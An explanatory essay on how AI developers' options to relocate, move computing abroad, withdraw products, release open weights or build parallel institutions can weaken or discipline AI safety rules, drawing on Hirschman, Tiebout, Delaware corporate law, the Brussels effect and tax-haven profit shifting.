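# How exit options weaken or discipline AI safety rules: relocation, open-weight forks and parallel institutions

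## What it means to exit an AI rule

To exit a rule is to leave its reach instead of obeying it or trying to change it. AI developers can do this in several ways, and on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close one of them. Companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes could get around the limits on buying advanced American chips by training their models on chips in someone else's data center abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule limits chip sales to such data centers and requires the centers to check who owns or controls their customers.

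The chip rule is part of a safety regime, meaning a set of rules that aim to prevent serious harm from AI, together with the bodies that enforce them. No regime covers everything, so a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can look for a location, legal form or release method they don't cover. Such exits could make the rules ineffective or force governments to write better ones. Social scientists asked which of these happens with railways and schools long before they asked it about AI.

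### Exit and voice

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which dealt with customers and members of organizations in decline. They can leave, which is exit, or use voice, defined in a passage the economist Susan Helper quotes in a study of firms and their suppliers as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". A regulated company can use voice through argument, lobbying, litigation or, where it has one, a vote.

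Hirschman started from the Nigerian state railway, which failed to improve its service even as it lost customers to trucks. Trucks competed even for loads that should have suited trains, such as groundnuts going some 800 miles from the north to the ports. Economists would normally expect a railway to respond to such competition by improving, but the public treasury covered this one's losses, so the missing revenue did little to alarm its managers. The shippers who left were also the ones who minded bad service most. Without the trucks, these shippers would have pestered managers and politicians until something changed.

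Exit therefore disciplines an organization only if the loss hurts it, and it can do damage by removing the best critics. A departure also shows that something is wrong without showing what. Hirschman did not think that exit always silences voice, however. Writing in 1993 about the end of East Germany, he acknowledged that rising emigration in 1989 had driven people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change.

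AI rules differ from the railway because the railway's customers were also the people who suffered from its poor service, whereas an AI rule restrains developers and mostly protects other people. Some of those people live in other countries, where they bear what economists call spillover harm and have no say in the rule. Shippers left the railway because the service was bad, but a developer may leave a state either because its rule is bad or because the rule has begun to work, and the departure looks the same in both cases. Keeping the developer is not purely a gain either, because it may use its voice to ask for less protection.

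### How a rule reaches a developer

A law binds a developer only through some link between the two. The most familiar link is territory, meaning that the company, its staff or its machines are inside the state. A rule that relies on this link is a location-based rule. If a state required safety tests for every large training run in a data center on its territory, a developer could avoid the requirement by training across the border, without losing any customers.

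States can also keep authority over a company through nationality or control, meaning where it has its legal home or who owns it. The November chip rule, for example, requires data centers to check for direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries, so a Chinese company gains little by renting the chips through a subsidiary in a third country.

A developer's host state, where it has its legal home or main operations, can usually base jurisdiction on both territory and nationality, and it can act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Two weeks later the government had lifted part of the ban and was deciding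 which companies could use the models, and OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of its own new model (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The department removed the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

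A market-access rule, by contrast, applies when someone sells or uses the product inside the territory, wherever the developer made it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that the EU's powers over general-purpose models cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of where it is headquartered. A developer can move its offices and servers and still owe the same duties in Europe. If the market is large enough, the developer may even follow the strict rule everywhere because separate versions cost too much, which scholars call the Brussels effect.

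The remaining link is the supply of something the developer needs. A laboratory in Shanghai with no office, owner or customer in the United States may still be affected by an American rule because it wants American chips. The weakness of this link is that chips can be shipped on from one country to another. The November rule also requires new licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under a US arms embargo, but Commerce, as quoted by Johnson, sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will be sent on from there.

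### Five routes out

Moving the company cuts the link of nationality or control. In the mildest version, the developer changes its legal home on paper and its staff stay where they are. In the fullest, the founders, staff and intellectual property all move, which also cuts the territorial link. Either way, the market link survives as long as the company still sells to its old customers. The state it leaves may contest the move, as China did after the AI company Manus moved to Singapore.

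Moving the computing cuts only the territorial link, and only for the work that moves. The developer stays where it is and trains or runs its models in another country, often in someone else's data center. This is easier than moving people because the developer can do it by contract, but it leaves the developer exposed to the host state and to whoever controls the chips.

A developer that withdraws a product gives up revenue to escape a market's rules. It may refuse to launch a model in a country, delay the launch, or remove one feature. The withdrawal has to be thorough. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a provider outside the EU falls under the AI Act even without European sales if organizations inside the EU use its system's output. Blocking European visitors to a website would not be enough if a business customer brought the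 results into the EU.

Open weights weaken several means of regulatory control at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the learned parameters of an open-weight model. After the release, its developer may still have duties but no longer controls the copies, so it cannot comply if a regulator orders it to switch the model off. Someone else may maintain an altered copy, called a fork, without the original safeguards. Users can also exit a rule this way. A firm that replaces a regulated online service with a downloaded model no longer relies on a provider that the regulator can inspect.

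Building a parallel institution changes which authority governs a place or an activity, and it can do so without the developer having to move. The new institution might be a zone with its own laws, a private regulator or a standards organization that competes with an existing one. This route usually requires a state's consent, so it depends on voice more than the other routes do.

### The main regimes in December 2026

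How much a developer gains by leaving an AI rule depends on what the rule requires. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections or require its withdrawal, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's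 evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications among high-risk uses, which fall under separate rules that will start only in December 2027 and August 2028.

American state laws are less demanding. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same year. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which considers mandated transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue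 above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. On November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

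The New York law gives AI companies little reason to relocate. OpenAI and Anthropic must register even though both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an address outside the state does not exempt a company. A single $3 million fine is also less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

The US federal government combines voluntary testing with compulsory export powers. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before selected partners receive them. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. By September 10 the White House had not published the testing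 framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer can leave this scheme by declining to take part, but the June episode showed that it cannot decline an export order.

Congress may override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a later Senate draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A developer that lobbies for an override is using voice to seek relief from state law that it could not get by leaving New York.

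The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* describes China's AI governance as part of a wider system of state oversight. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could sway public opinion also require a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Developers that don't offer generative AI services to the mainland public fall outside the measures, which in this respect resemble a market-access rule.

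### Leaving, threatening to leave and investing elsewhere

Public debate often uses "exit" for both actual departures and threats to depart, which need different evidence. When a company changes its legal home, moves a training run or withdraws a product, the departure has a date, so one can compare what happened before and after. A threat to depart is still voice in Hirschman's scheme, because the developer makes it to change the rule. Threats are easy to make, but later work on the scheme suggests that a government gives way when the developer could really leave and the government values its staying more than what the policy would bring. A successful threat produces no departure, so a count of companies that moved will miss some of the cases in which exit had the most influence.

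A shift in new investment is harder to see than a move of offices or registration. A company can leave both in place but put its next data center or research team in another country, and nobody announces that a safety rule was the reason. Often it wasn't, since electricity, land and the supply of engineers also affect where companies build. A fall in new projects after a law passes is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it without a comparison to similar places that passed no such law.

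### What the evidence has to decide

Critics of exit fear a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract or keep mobile firms. In a United Nations University essay, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a state with fewer restrictions, making the avoidance of safety rules a competitive advantage. He adds that rules that differ between states favor large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The essay names no developer that has moved for this reason, so its account of relocation remains a hypothesis.

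The opposing position starts from the failings of regulators. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments use AI rules to promote national interests and that companies sometimes try to capture the regulatory framework. Governments then have to weigh the risk of fragmentation against the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms profit from the difference between two sets of rules while doing much the same thing. If capture is a real danger, a single regime with no exits could leave everyone stuck with bad rules. The federal testing scheme is a small example. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside has a chance to catch errors. A rival assessor might expose a poor test, but it might also attract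 developers by offering an easier one.

If the critics are right, a government that loses a developer, or fears losing one, will relax the duties that prevent harm. If the defenders are right, it will fix whatever was needlessly burdensome or badly designed and keep the protection. The Nigerian railway case suggests a third outcome, in which the authority hardly notices the loss and leaves a bad rule in place, while fewer people remain who know enough to object.

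## When the option to leave lowers standards and when it raises them

When a developer can leave, what happens to a rule depends on two comparisons. The developer compares the cost of obeying the rule with the cost of escaping it, while the state weighs the harm the rule prevents at home against the business the state might lose.

### What leaving costs the developer

Let C be the yearly cost of complying with a rule, beyond what the developer would spend on compliance elsewhere. Let M be the yearly cost of moving. It includes the expense of relocation, spread over several years, and any lasting disadvantage of the new place, such as dearer electricity or engineers who refuse to go. Under a location-based rule, the developer leaves when

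C > M

*The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) describes the same condition in the work of the legal scholar Richard Revesz, where a factory relocates whenever moving costs less than the factory would save on pollution controls.

Moving does not help against a market-access rule. The developer can escape only by giving up the market. If P is the yearly profit from that market before the cost of compliance, the developer withdraws when

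C > P

Suppose, using invented annual figures, that compliance costs a developer $200 million, moving costs $100 million and the market brings in $2 billion of profit. The developer saves $100 million by leaving a state with a location-based rule. Under a market-access rule with the same duties, withdrawing would save $200 million but forfeit $2 billion, so the developer complies. The government could make the market-access rule almost ten times as costly before the developer gave up the market. However, a small country whose market yielded only $50 million would lose the product even if compliance still cost $200 million.

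Neither inequality depends on whether the rule is any good, only on what it costs.

### What the host state stands to lose

Suppose the rule prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability), of which $100 million would fall on the host state's residents. If the state keeps the rule, the developer moves part of its business and the state loses $150 million a year in taxes and jobs. That loss exceeds the harm avoided within the state, so a government that considers only its own residents drops the rule. The world would be better off with the rule, since the $1 billion of avoided harm far exceeds the $200 million cost of compliance, and most of the lost jobs and taxes reappear in another country.

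In general, the state keeps the rule only if the home share of the harm, multiplied by the total harm prevented, exceeds its own loss. The result changes at a home share of 15%:

| Home share of harm | Harm prevented at home | Loss of taxes and jobs | State's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $150 million | Drops the rule |
| 10% | $100 million | $150 million | Drops the rule |
| 15% | $150 million | $150 million | Indifferent |
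| 20% | $200 million | $150 million | Keeps the rule |
| 50% | $500 million | $150 million | Keeps the rule |

The example favors the rule by assuming that it still prevents the harm after some of the business has left. If the developer takes the dangerous work with it and sells the same model from abroad, the state loses the $150 million and prevents nothing, so it would drop the rule at any home share. A state that drives away the developer of a model that helps hackers is still exposed to those hackers. This differs from ordinary pollution, where a town at least gets cleaner air when a smelter leaves.

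Pollution offers evidence that governments neglect harm to outsiders. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong (2008), *Fiscal Decentralization and Land Policies*, Shelby Gerking describes Arik Levinson's model, in which firms dispose of toxic waste at home or ship it to another state. If a 1% rise in the cost of disposal reduces disposal at home by 1%, the best price for a state's own residents is the social cost of disposal multiplied by the share of waste that stays in the state, so when half the waste leaves, firms pay half the cost of the damage.

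Gerking also reviews studies of what governments have done. One found higher toxic emissions from factories in counties that border another state. Another found that states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act let water quality fall by about 4% where rivers flowed into other states, at a downstream cost of about $17 million. These effects are modest, and they can occur without any firm threatening to leave. The evidence for a general race to the bottom is weaker. Several of the studies found little sign that the environment suffered when states could take the lead on environmental policy. Firms have also been less responsive than the theory predicts. In Gerking's own data on about 8,000 plants from 1988 to 2004, the disposal of one group of toxic solvents did not respond to changes in state taxes. Those taxes were only a small part of the cost of disposal, which fits the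 first inequality, since a small burden rarely justifies an expensive change.

The share of harm that falls within the state matters less when the harm is catastrophic, because the total is so large. If the rule in the example prevented $10 billion of expected harm instead of $1 billion, a state that believed the estimate would keep the rule out of self-interest as long as at least 1.5% of the harm fell within its borders. The dispute is then mostly about the probability of disaster, and a state eager to keep a developer has a reason to favor low estimates.

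*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar for companies. It models two AI firms that each choose how fast to advance, knowing that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Evenly matched firms pause if their capabilities are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, and race if they are far beyond it. A slower pace becomes easier to sustain if the firms count some of society's losses as their own.

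### The case for competition between states

The best-known argument that exit improves government is about suburbs. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) asked how a government can learn what public services people want when they have reason to understate their wishes to avoid the tax. He argued that people reveal their wishes by moving. A family that picks a town for its schools, or for a beach with lifeguards paid for by local taxes, is like a shopper choosing among goods at posted prices.

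Tiebout listed seven assumptions. The first four are that people move freely, know how communities differ, have many to choose from and are not tied down by jobs, as if everyone lived on dividends. The other three are that one community's services neither help nor harm another, that each community has a best size, and that communities below that size try to attract newcomers while those above it do the opposite. Tiebout knew that the fifth assumption might not hold. A town benefits if the next one sprays its elms against disease, and suffers if the next one neglects its policing. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration" may be the answer, and he cited the FBI as an example. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, stated the theory rigorously and concluded that it works only under special assumptions that make local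 public goods essentially private.

Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, applied the idea to mobile capital instead of mobile residents. In their model, local officials choose a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality, and more capital means higher wages. If the workers in each jurisdiction are alike and the majority decides, officials set the tax at zero and tighten the environmental standard until the last improvement costs as much as residents would pay for it. Competition then produces the right amount of protection because residents bear both the pollution and the loss of wages. But if a jurisdiction taxes capital, or if its residents differ in their interests, competition also distorts the environmental standard.

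Revesz used this model against the traditional account of the race to the bottom. In that account, as Swire describes it, two similar states start with the right standard, perhaps seven on a ten-point scale. One drops to four to attract factories, the other follows, and both end up with the same factories as before and dirtier air. Revesz replied that no formal model supported this story and that competition between states should be as healthy as competition between firms. Swire answered that the model excludes the problem by assuming that no pollution crosses borders, that officials can measure every cost and benefit, and that they always do what their citizens want.

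Cross-border AI harm violates the assumption about neighbors most plainly. Tiebout's families can leave a badly run town, but moving would do little to protect people from AI harm, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease can reach them in the next country too.

Officials cannot measure the benefits and drawbacks well either. If a state loosens a limit on smoke, it can count hospital admissions a few years later. But after loosening a safety test for frontier models (the most capable models at any time), it may see no harm for years and learn little from that, because the disaster it worries about is rare. Officials can therefore estimate the jobs a developer promises more easily than the harm a test prevents.

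Firms also have a political advantage. Swire draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a few firms with a great deal at stake organize more easily than a large public in which each person has a little at stake. The foreigners and future generations whom an AI rule protects have no vote in the host state. In Oates and Schwab's model, the tax on capital is zero, so a state loses no revenue when capital leaves. Governments do tax AI companies and their employees, so the model's favorable result leaves out losses like the $150 million in the example above.

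Few places have the engineers, electricity and chips that frontier development needs, so there are far fewer competing jurisdictions than Tiebout's model assumes. This scarcity limits the benefits of choice, but it also raises the cost of moving and gives an established host state some room to keep a costly rule.

The premises hold better for local matters. If a data center is noisy or strains the water supply, the residents who suffer can also vote on it and benefit from the taxes it pays. Competition between towns over noise and water rules may work much as Oates and Schwab predicted. It would be a mistake to extend that result to the risk that a model trained in the data center poses to people elsewhere.

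### Why Delaware is a poor guide to AI safety

American corporate law is the longest-running test of whether competition between legal systems produces good rules. A company can incorporate in any state without moving its staff, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Starting in the late nineteenth century, New Jersey and Delaware relaxed many restrictions on companies, and Delaware became the leading legal home for large ones.

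William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, condemned the result in 1974. He argued that because managers chose the state of incorporation, states competed by offering rules that favored managers over shareholders. He wanted a federal minimum standard. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that managers could not exploit such rules for long. In Swire's summary, a company under bad law would find it harder to raise capital, or its share price would fall, making a takeover more likely. Both agreed that competition had made the law more lenient, but disagreed about whether this was bad for shareholders.

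Later researchers used share prices to try to settle the question. In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano found that prices tended to rise around the time companies changed their legal home, which supported Winter. But companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, so the rise may not reflect the law itself. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines compared companies by the ratio of their market value to the value of their assets and found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar ones elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian reported in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that this advantage existed only among small companies and only until 1996. Competition does not seem to have seriously harmed shareholders, but the evidence that it benefits them is weak.

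Lucian Bebchuk's *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) argues that competition between states can produce good corporate law where shareholders notice a rule's effects and the share price reflects them. Competition does worse where a rule lets managers take large sums from shareholders, and worse still where the costs fall on people outside the company.

Shareholders have protection against bad law because they can offer less for shares when they expect managers to abuse lenient rules. Founders who choose those rules then raise less money, so they bear a loss before any abuse happens. People whom an AI-assisted cyberattack might harm have no such transaction with the developer, so they can't penalize lenient rules by offering less. If a lenient rule saves the developer money, its share price may even rise as the danger to outsiders grows.

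Lawsuits and insurance can make a company's share price reflect some of the harm it does to outsiders, since investors will worry about damages if victims can sue. But a company can pay no more than it has, so its shareholders bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe that exceeds its assets, and victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them. Even if Winter was entirely right about Delaware, competition between states over safety rules could still favor those that protect outsiders least.

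### How strict rules spread

Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), and his main example was car emissions. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 it raised national standards to California's level. In 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced they would adopt California's next, stricter limits.

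Swire identifies three mechanisms in Vogel's account. Producers that already meet the strict standard in order to sell in a rich market have less reason to oppose it at home. Local producers may find the standard easier to meet than their rivals do, and so support it as a competitive advantage. Once one producer has met the standard at reasonable cost, others can no longer argue that it is impossible.

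The effect works much better for products than for the processes that make them. California can ban a car that pollutes too much, but it has trouble banning a clean car because the Nevada factory that made it pollutes. Its inspectors would need Nevada's cooperation, and American and international trade law both restrict such bans. AI rules cover both products and processes. A rule against selling models in Europe that help users make weapons applies to the product, while a rule that developers must protect a model's parameters from theft applies to a process that may take place thousands of miles away. The EU AI Act requires developers to follow some process rules as a condition of selling in Europe. This gives the AI Office leverage, but the office will often have to rely on documents that the developer supplies.

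The legal scholar Anu Bradford built on Vogel's work. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU can set rules for much of the world without a treaty or another government's consent. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) names five conditions for this effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, the will to set strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and a product that companies cannot easily split into separate versions.

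Europe meets the market condition, but not by a wide margin. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a European Commission estimate that put the EU at about 22% of the world AI market. The Commission assumed that Europe's share of AI would match its share of software, and it made the estimate before ChatGPT was released. Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that growth elsewhere weakens Europe's influence, because a larger outside market makes it worthwhile to develop a separate product for it. If the AI Act proves very costly, it could also shrink Europe's share.

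Regulatory capacity is a weaker point because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. *From Code to Compliance*, a paper by the think tank interface, argues that the success of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models depends on building up that office. The threat of fines can do little to change a developer's testing if the regulator lacks the staff to tell a good test from a poor one.

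The EU has been more willing than other large markets to set strict rules. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called the EU's AI Act by far the world's most comprehensive legal framework on AI. The code of practice turns the Act's duties into specific measures, including safety testing, systemic risk assessment and incident reporting, according to OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral signed the code. The EU's decision to postpone its rules on high-risk uses suggests that its willingness to be strict has limits.

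Whether the target can move depends on what the rule covers. A rule on the models European customers use has a fixed target because those customers will not move abroad to avoid it, but developers can move training elsewhere. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, a student fellowship paper, Josephson applied Bradford's five conditions to rules that California might adopt. He put the chance that companies would follow the rules elsewhere at about 80% for rules on personal data in training and for risk tiers like Europe's, but at about 20% for rules that apply above a threshold of training computation. One reason for the low figure was that a developer could offer California a copy of the model saved before its training crossed the threshold. The percentages are one author's judgment, but the example shows how a threshold can itself give developers a way to avoid a rule.

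Dividing the product is the condition on which frontier models are hardest to classify. Suppose that a separate European version costs S a year to maintain, and that applying the European rule in all other markets costs G in extra expense and lost revenue. The developer follows the rule everywhere when

G < S

Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so S is high for any rule that changes the base model itself. Once a developer tests a model for the AI Office to see how well it can assist cyberattacks, it doesn't need to repeat the test for other markets, so G is close to zero. But developers can cheaply add a filter, disable a feature or delay a launch in one region. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies responded to earlier European digital rules by redesigning only the services they offer in Europe.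 European rules on testing the base model should therefore spread further than rules on how a finished service behaves. If S and G are both large, a company may prefer to leave a modest market, so indivisibility does not guarantee that a strict rule spreads.

The available data show that the EU AI Act has some influence abroad. A Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies found that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026). The foundation described the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based". A mention in a disclosure is a weak measure, because a foreign company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act anyway. A better measure would be how many companies apply the Act's requirements to customers outside the EU.

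### The game between governments and companies

Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail when the five conditions hold. Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold expect a different outcome for AI, based on a simple three-step game.

In the first step, a government decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. Governments usually start there because they have police, courts and information at home, and enforcement abroad is expensive. In the second step, companies comply, withdraw or evade. In this model, a company evades by moving an activity to a more lenient country while hoping to keep supplying its customers in the first one. Digital services make this easier, since customs officers cannot seize a website at the border. For example, Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the doctrine of fair use, while European readers could still use the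 service. In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad.

The game has four possible results within a single country. The government may never regulate, because it sees little harm or thinks enforcement would cost too much. If it does regulate, all companies may comply, some may comply while others evade the rules, or companies may leave the market.

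Exit can improve a rule at the third step. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The law made the location of the server irrelevant for American companies. In the earlier example, a government that replaces a location-based rule with a market-access rule raises the price of escape from M ($100 million) to P ($2 billion). A developer that expects such a change saves little by moving, and Lancieri gives this anticipation as a reason why evasion is fairly rare.

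The game becomes less favorable once governments respond to each other. A company that moves can share its gains with a lenient host through jobs and taxes, which encourages the host to stay lenient and pass the harm on to other countries. Governments may also write rules to favor their own industries. The paper describes four international outcomes: several local regimes that tolerate some evasion, agreed international standards, one large market's rules adopted everywhere, and fragmentation, in which each country insists on its own rules regardless of the consequences.

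Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict that AI rules will be fragmented, with occasional cooperation, because governments see leadership in AI as too important to let another state write the rules. This outweighs the savings that companies would make from a single standard. They also point to a gap in the AI Act. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but lawyers dispute whether that law covers training outside the EU, so a developer might train abroad and still sell in Europe. In a later summary, they treat the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, as an invitation to companies to shift their operations to the United States.

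The model puts the possible moves in order, but it is supported by examples, not estimates of how often governments reach the third step or how long they take to get there. Delay matters because the technology changes within months. Part of the Brussels effect could also survive the predicted fragmentation, because developers can maintain different content filters for different countries and still run one set of safety tests on the base model.

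### Do governments overestimate the loss?

A government may weaken a rule because it believes that developers will leave or fall behind, even if few would. Abiri (2025) disputes this belief in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that since 2022 policymakers have accepted that they must give up safety oversight to win a race, partly because they assume that oversight slows development enough to matter. If Abiri is right, the host state in the earlier example overestimates its loss. If the true loss were $80 million instead of $150 million, the state would keep the rule even at a home share of 10%. Developers that threaten to leave also have a reason to exaggerate this loss.

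Abiri's comparison with China is his most direct evidence. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, although American opponents of regulation often portray its developers as unrestrained. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the official review within weeks once companies knew what documents to supply, but that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. The example shows that a country can regulate AI and remain a strong competitor. It doesn't show that regulation burdens developers little, since a six-month delay is serious in this industry.

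Abiri relies on Bradford's argument that Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration explain more of its technology gap with the United States than digital regulation does. Abiri's evidence from business is less convincing. IBM reported that standards for recording the origin of data cut clearance time for outside data by 58%, but IBM sells AI governance products. Companies that tested financial products under a British regulator's supervision raised more money afterward, but the regulator chose which companies to admit and may have picked promising ones.

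Abiri accepts that badly designed rules are expensive. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks disproportionately. In such cases the government may learn something useful about the rule from a threat to leave, and it can respond by making compliance cheaper without dropping the protection. For example, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees from 1992. With that money and later reforms, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while companies still had to submit their drugs for approval.

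## Moving the legal home on paper: the record of tax havens

Moving only documents costs a developer much less than relocating engineers and machines. Multinational companies have avoided corporate taxes this way for decades by booking profit in tax havens, which are countries or territories that offer foreign companies low or zero tax rates and often light regulation. Governments have since created a global minimum tax to stop this, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from parts of it.

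### How profit moves while the staff stay put

A multinational is legally a group of separate companies, and each country taxes the profit of the companies located there. When one company in the group buys from another in a different country, the price, called the transfer price, moves profit between the two countries without changing the group's total earnings.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes three ways multinational groups shift profits to tax havens. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell to a sister company in a haven at low prices and buy from it at high ones. It can also borrow from the sister company and deduct the interest. Or the group can transfer patents, trademarks or algorithms to a subsidiary in the haven, which then collects the income from them.

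The last method suits software companies well. Engineers in a high-tax country write a program, and their employer transfers the rights to a subsidiary in a haven that may have only a handful of staff. The subsidiary licenses the program back to the group companies that sell it, and they deduct the royalty from their taxable profit. Tax authorities generally insist on the price unrelated companies would have agreed on, but a unique program has no comparable market price, so the group has a lot of room to set its own.

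Suppose a group makes $400 million of profit in a home state with a 25% tax. It then assigns its software to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax and pays that subsidiary a royalty of $350 million a year:

| | Without the haven | With the haven |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the home state | $400 million | $50 million |
| Profit in the haven | $0 | $350 million |
| Tax in the home state (25%) | $100 million | $12.5 million |
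| Tax in the haven (5%) | $0 | $17.5 million |
| Total tax | $100 million | $30 million |

The group saves $70 million a year without moving any employees or customers. The home state loses $87.5 million, and the haven gains $17.5 million, a lot of money for a small island. Tørsløv and colleagues found that havens collect more tax relative to their national income than countries with higher rates do.

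### Measuring the shifted profit

Companies do not report how much profit they shift, so economists infer it. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman used national statistics on wages and profits to compare foreign-owned companies with local ones in each haven. Local companies in havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit per dollar of wages, while foreign-owned companies in Ireland make $8. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned companies are slightly less profitable than local ones.

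The method treats the excess as shifted profit. If foreign companies in a haven pay $1 billion in wages and report $8 billion in profit, while local companies earn 35 cents of profit per dollar of wages, the foreign companies would have earned $350 million at the local rate. The method counts the other $7.65 billion as shifted.

By this measure, multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their parent companies' home countries in 2015, or about $616 billion. American multinationals shifted more than half of theirs, and others shifted about a quarter. Without this shifting, recorded profits would have been about 20% higher in the EU's high-tax countries and 55% lower in the havens.

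Ordinary advantages such as better machinery or more research appear to explain little of the higher profitability of foreign companies in havens. The paper estimates that differences in capital explain at most 10% of the excess, and havens employed only 8% of the research staff of American companies' foreign affiliates in 2014. A separate calculation from cross-border payments of royalties and interest gave a similar total. In the 1960s and 1970s, American affiliates were about as profitable in havens as elsewhere, but by 2015 they earned $3.46 per dollar of wages in havens and 46 cents in other countries.

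The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study, which put the share at 40%, confused tax competition between developed countries with tax evasion. The study's list of havens does include Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and much profit shifting is legal. The distinction matters for judging whether anyone did wrong, but legal and illegal transfers both move profit away from where the work is done.

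The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated in October 2023 that multinationals had shifted $1 trillion in profits in 2022, at a cost of almost 10% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*. The amount shifted has risen since 2015, but total profits grew too, so the rise alone does not show that companies shifted a larger share. Delis (2025) also found extensive shifting, using a different method and company data from 100 countries.

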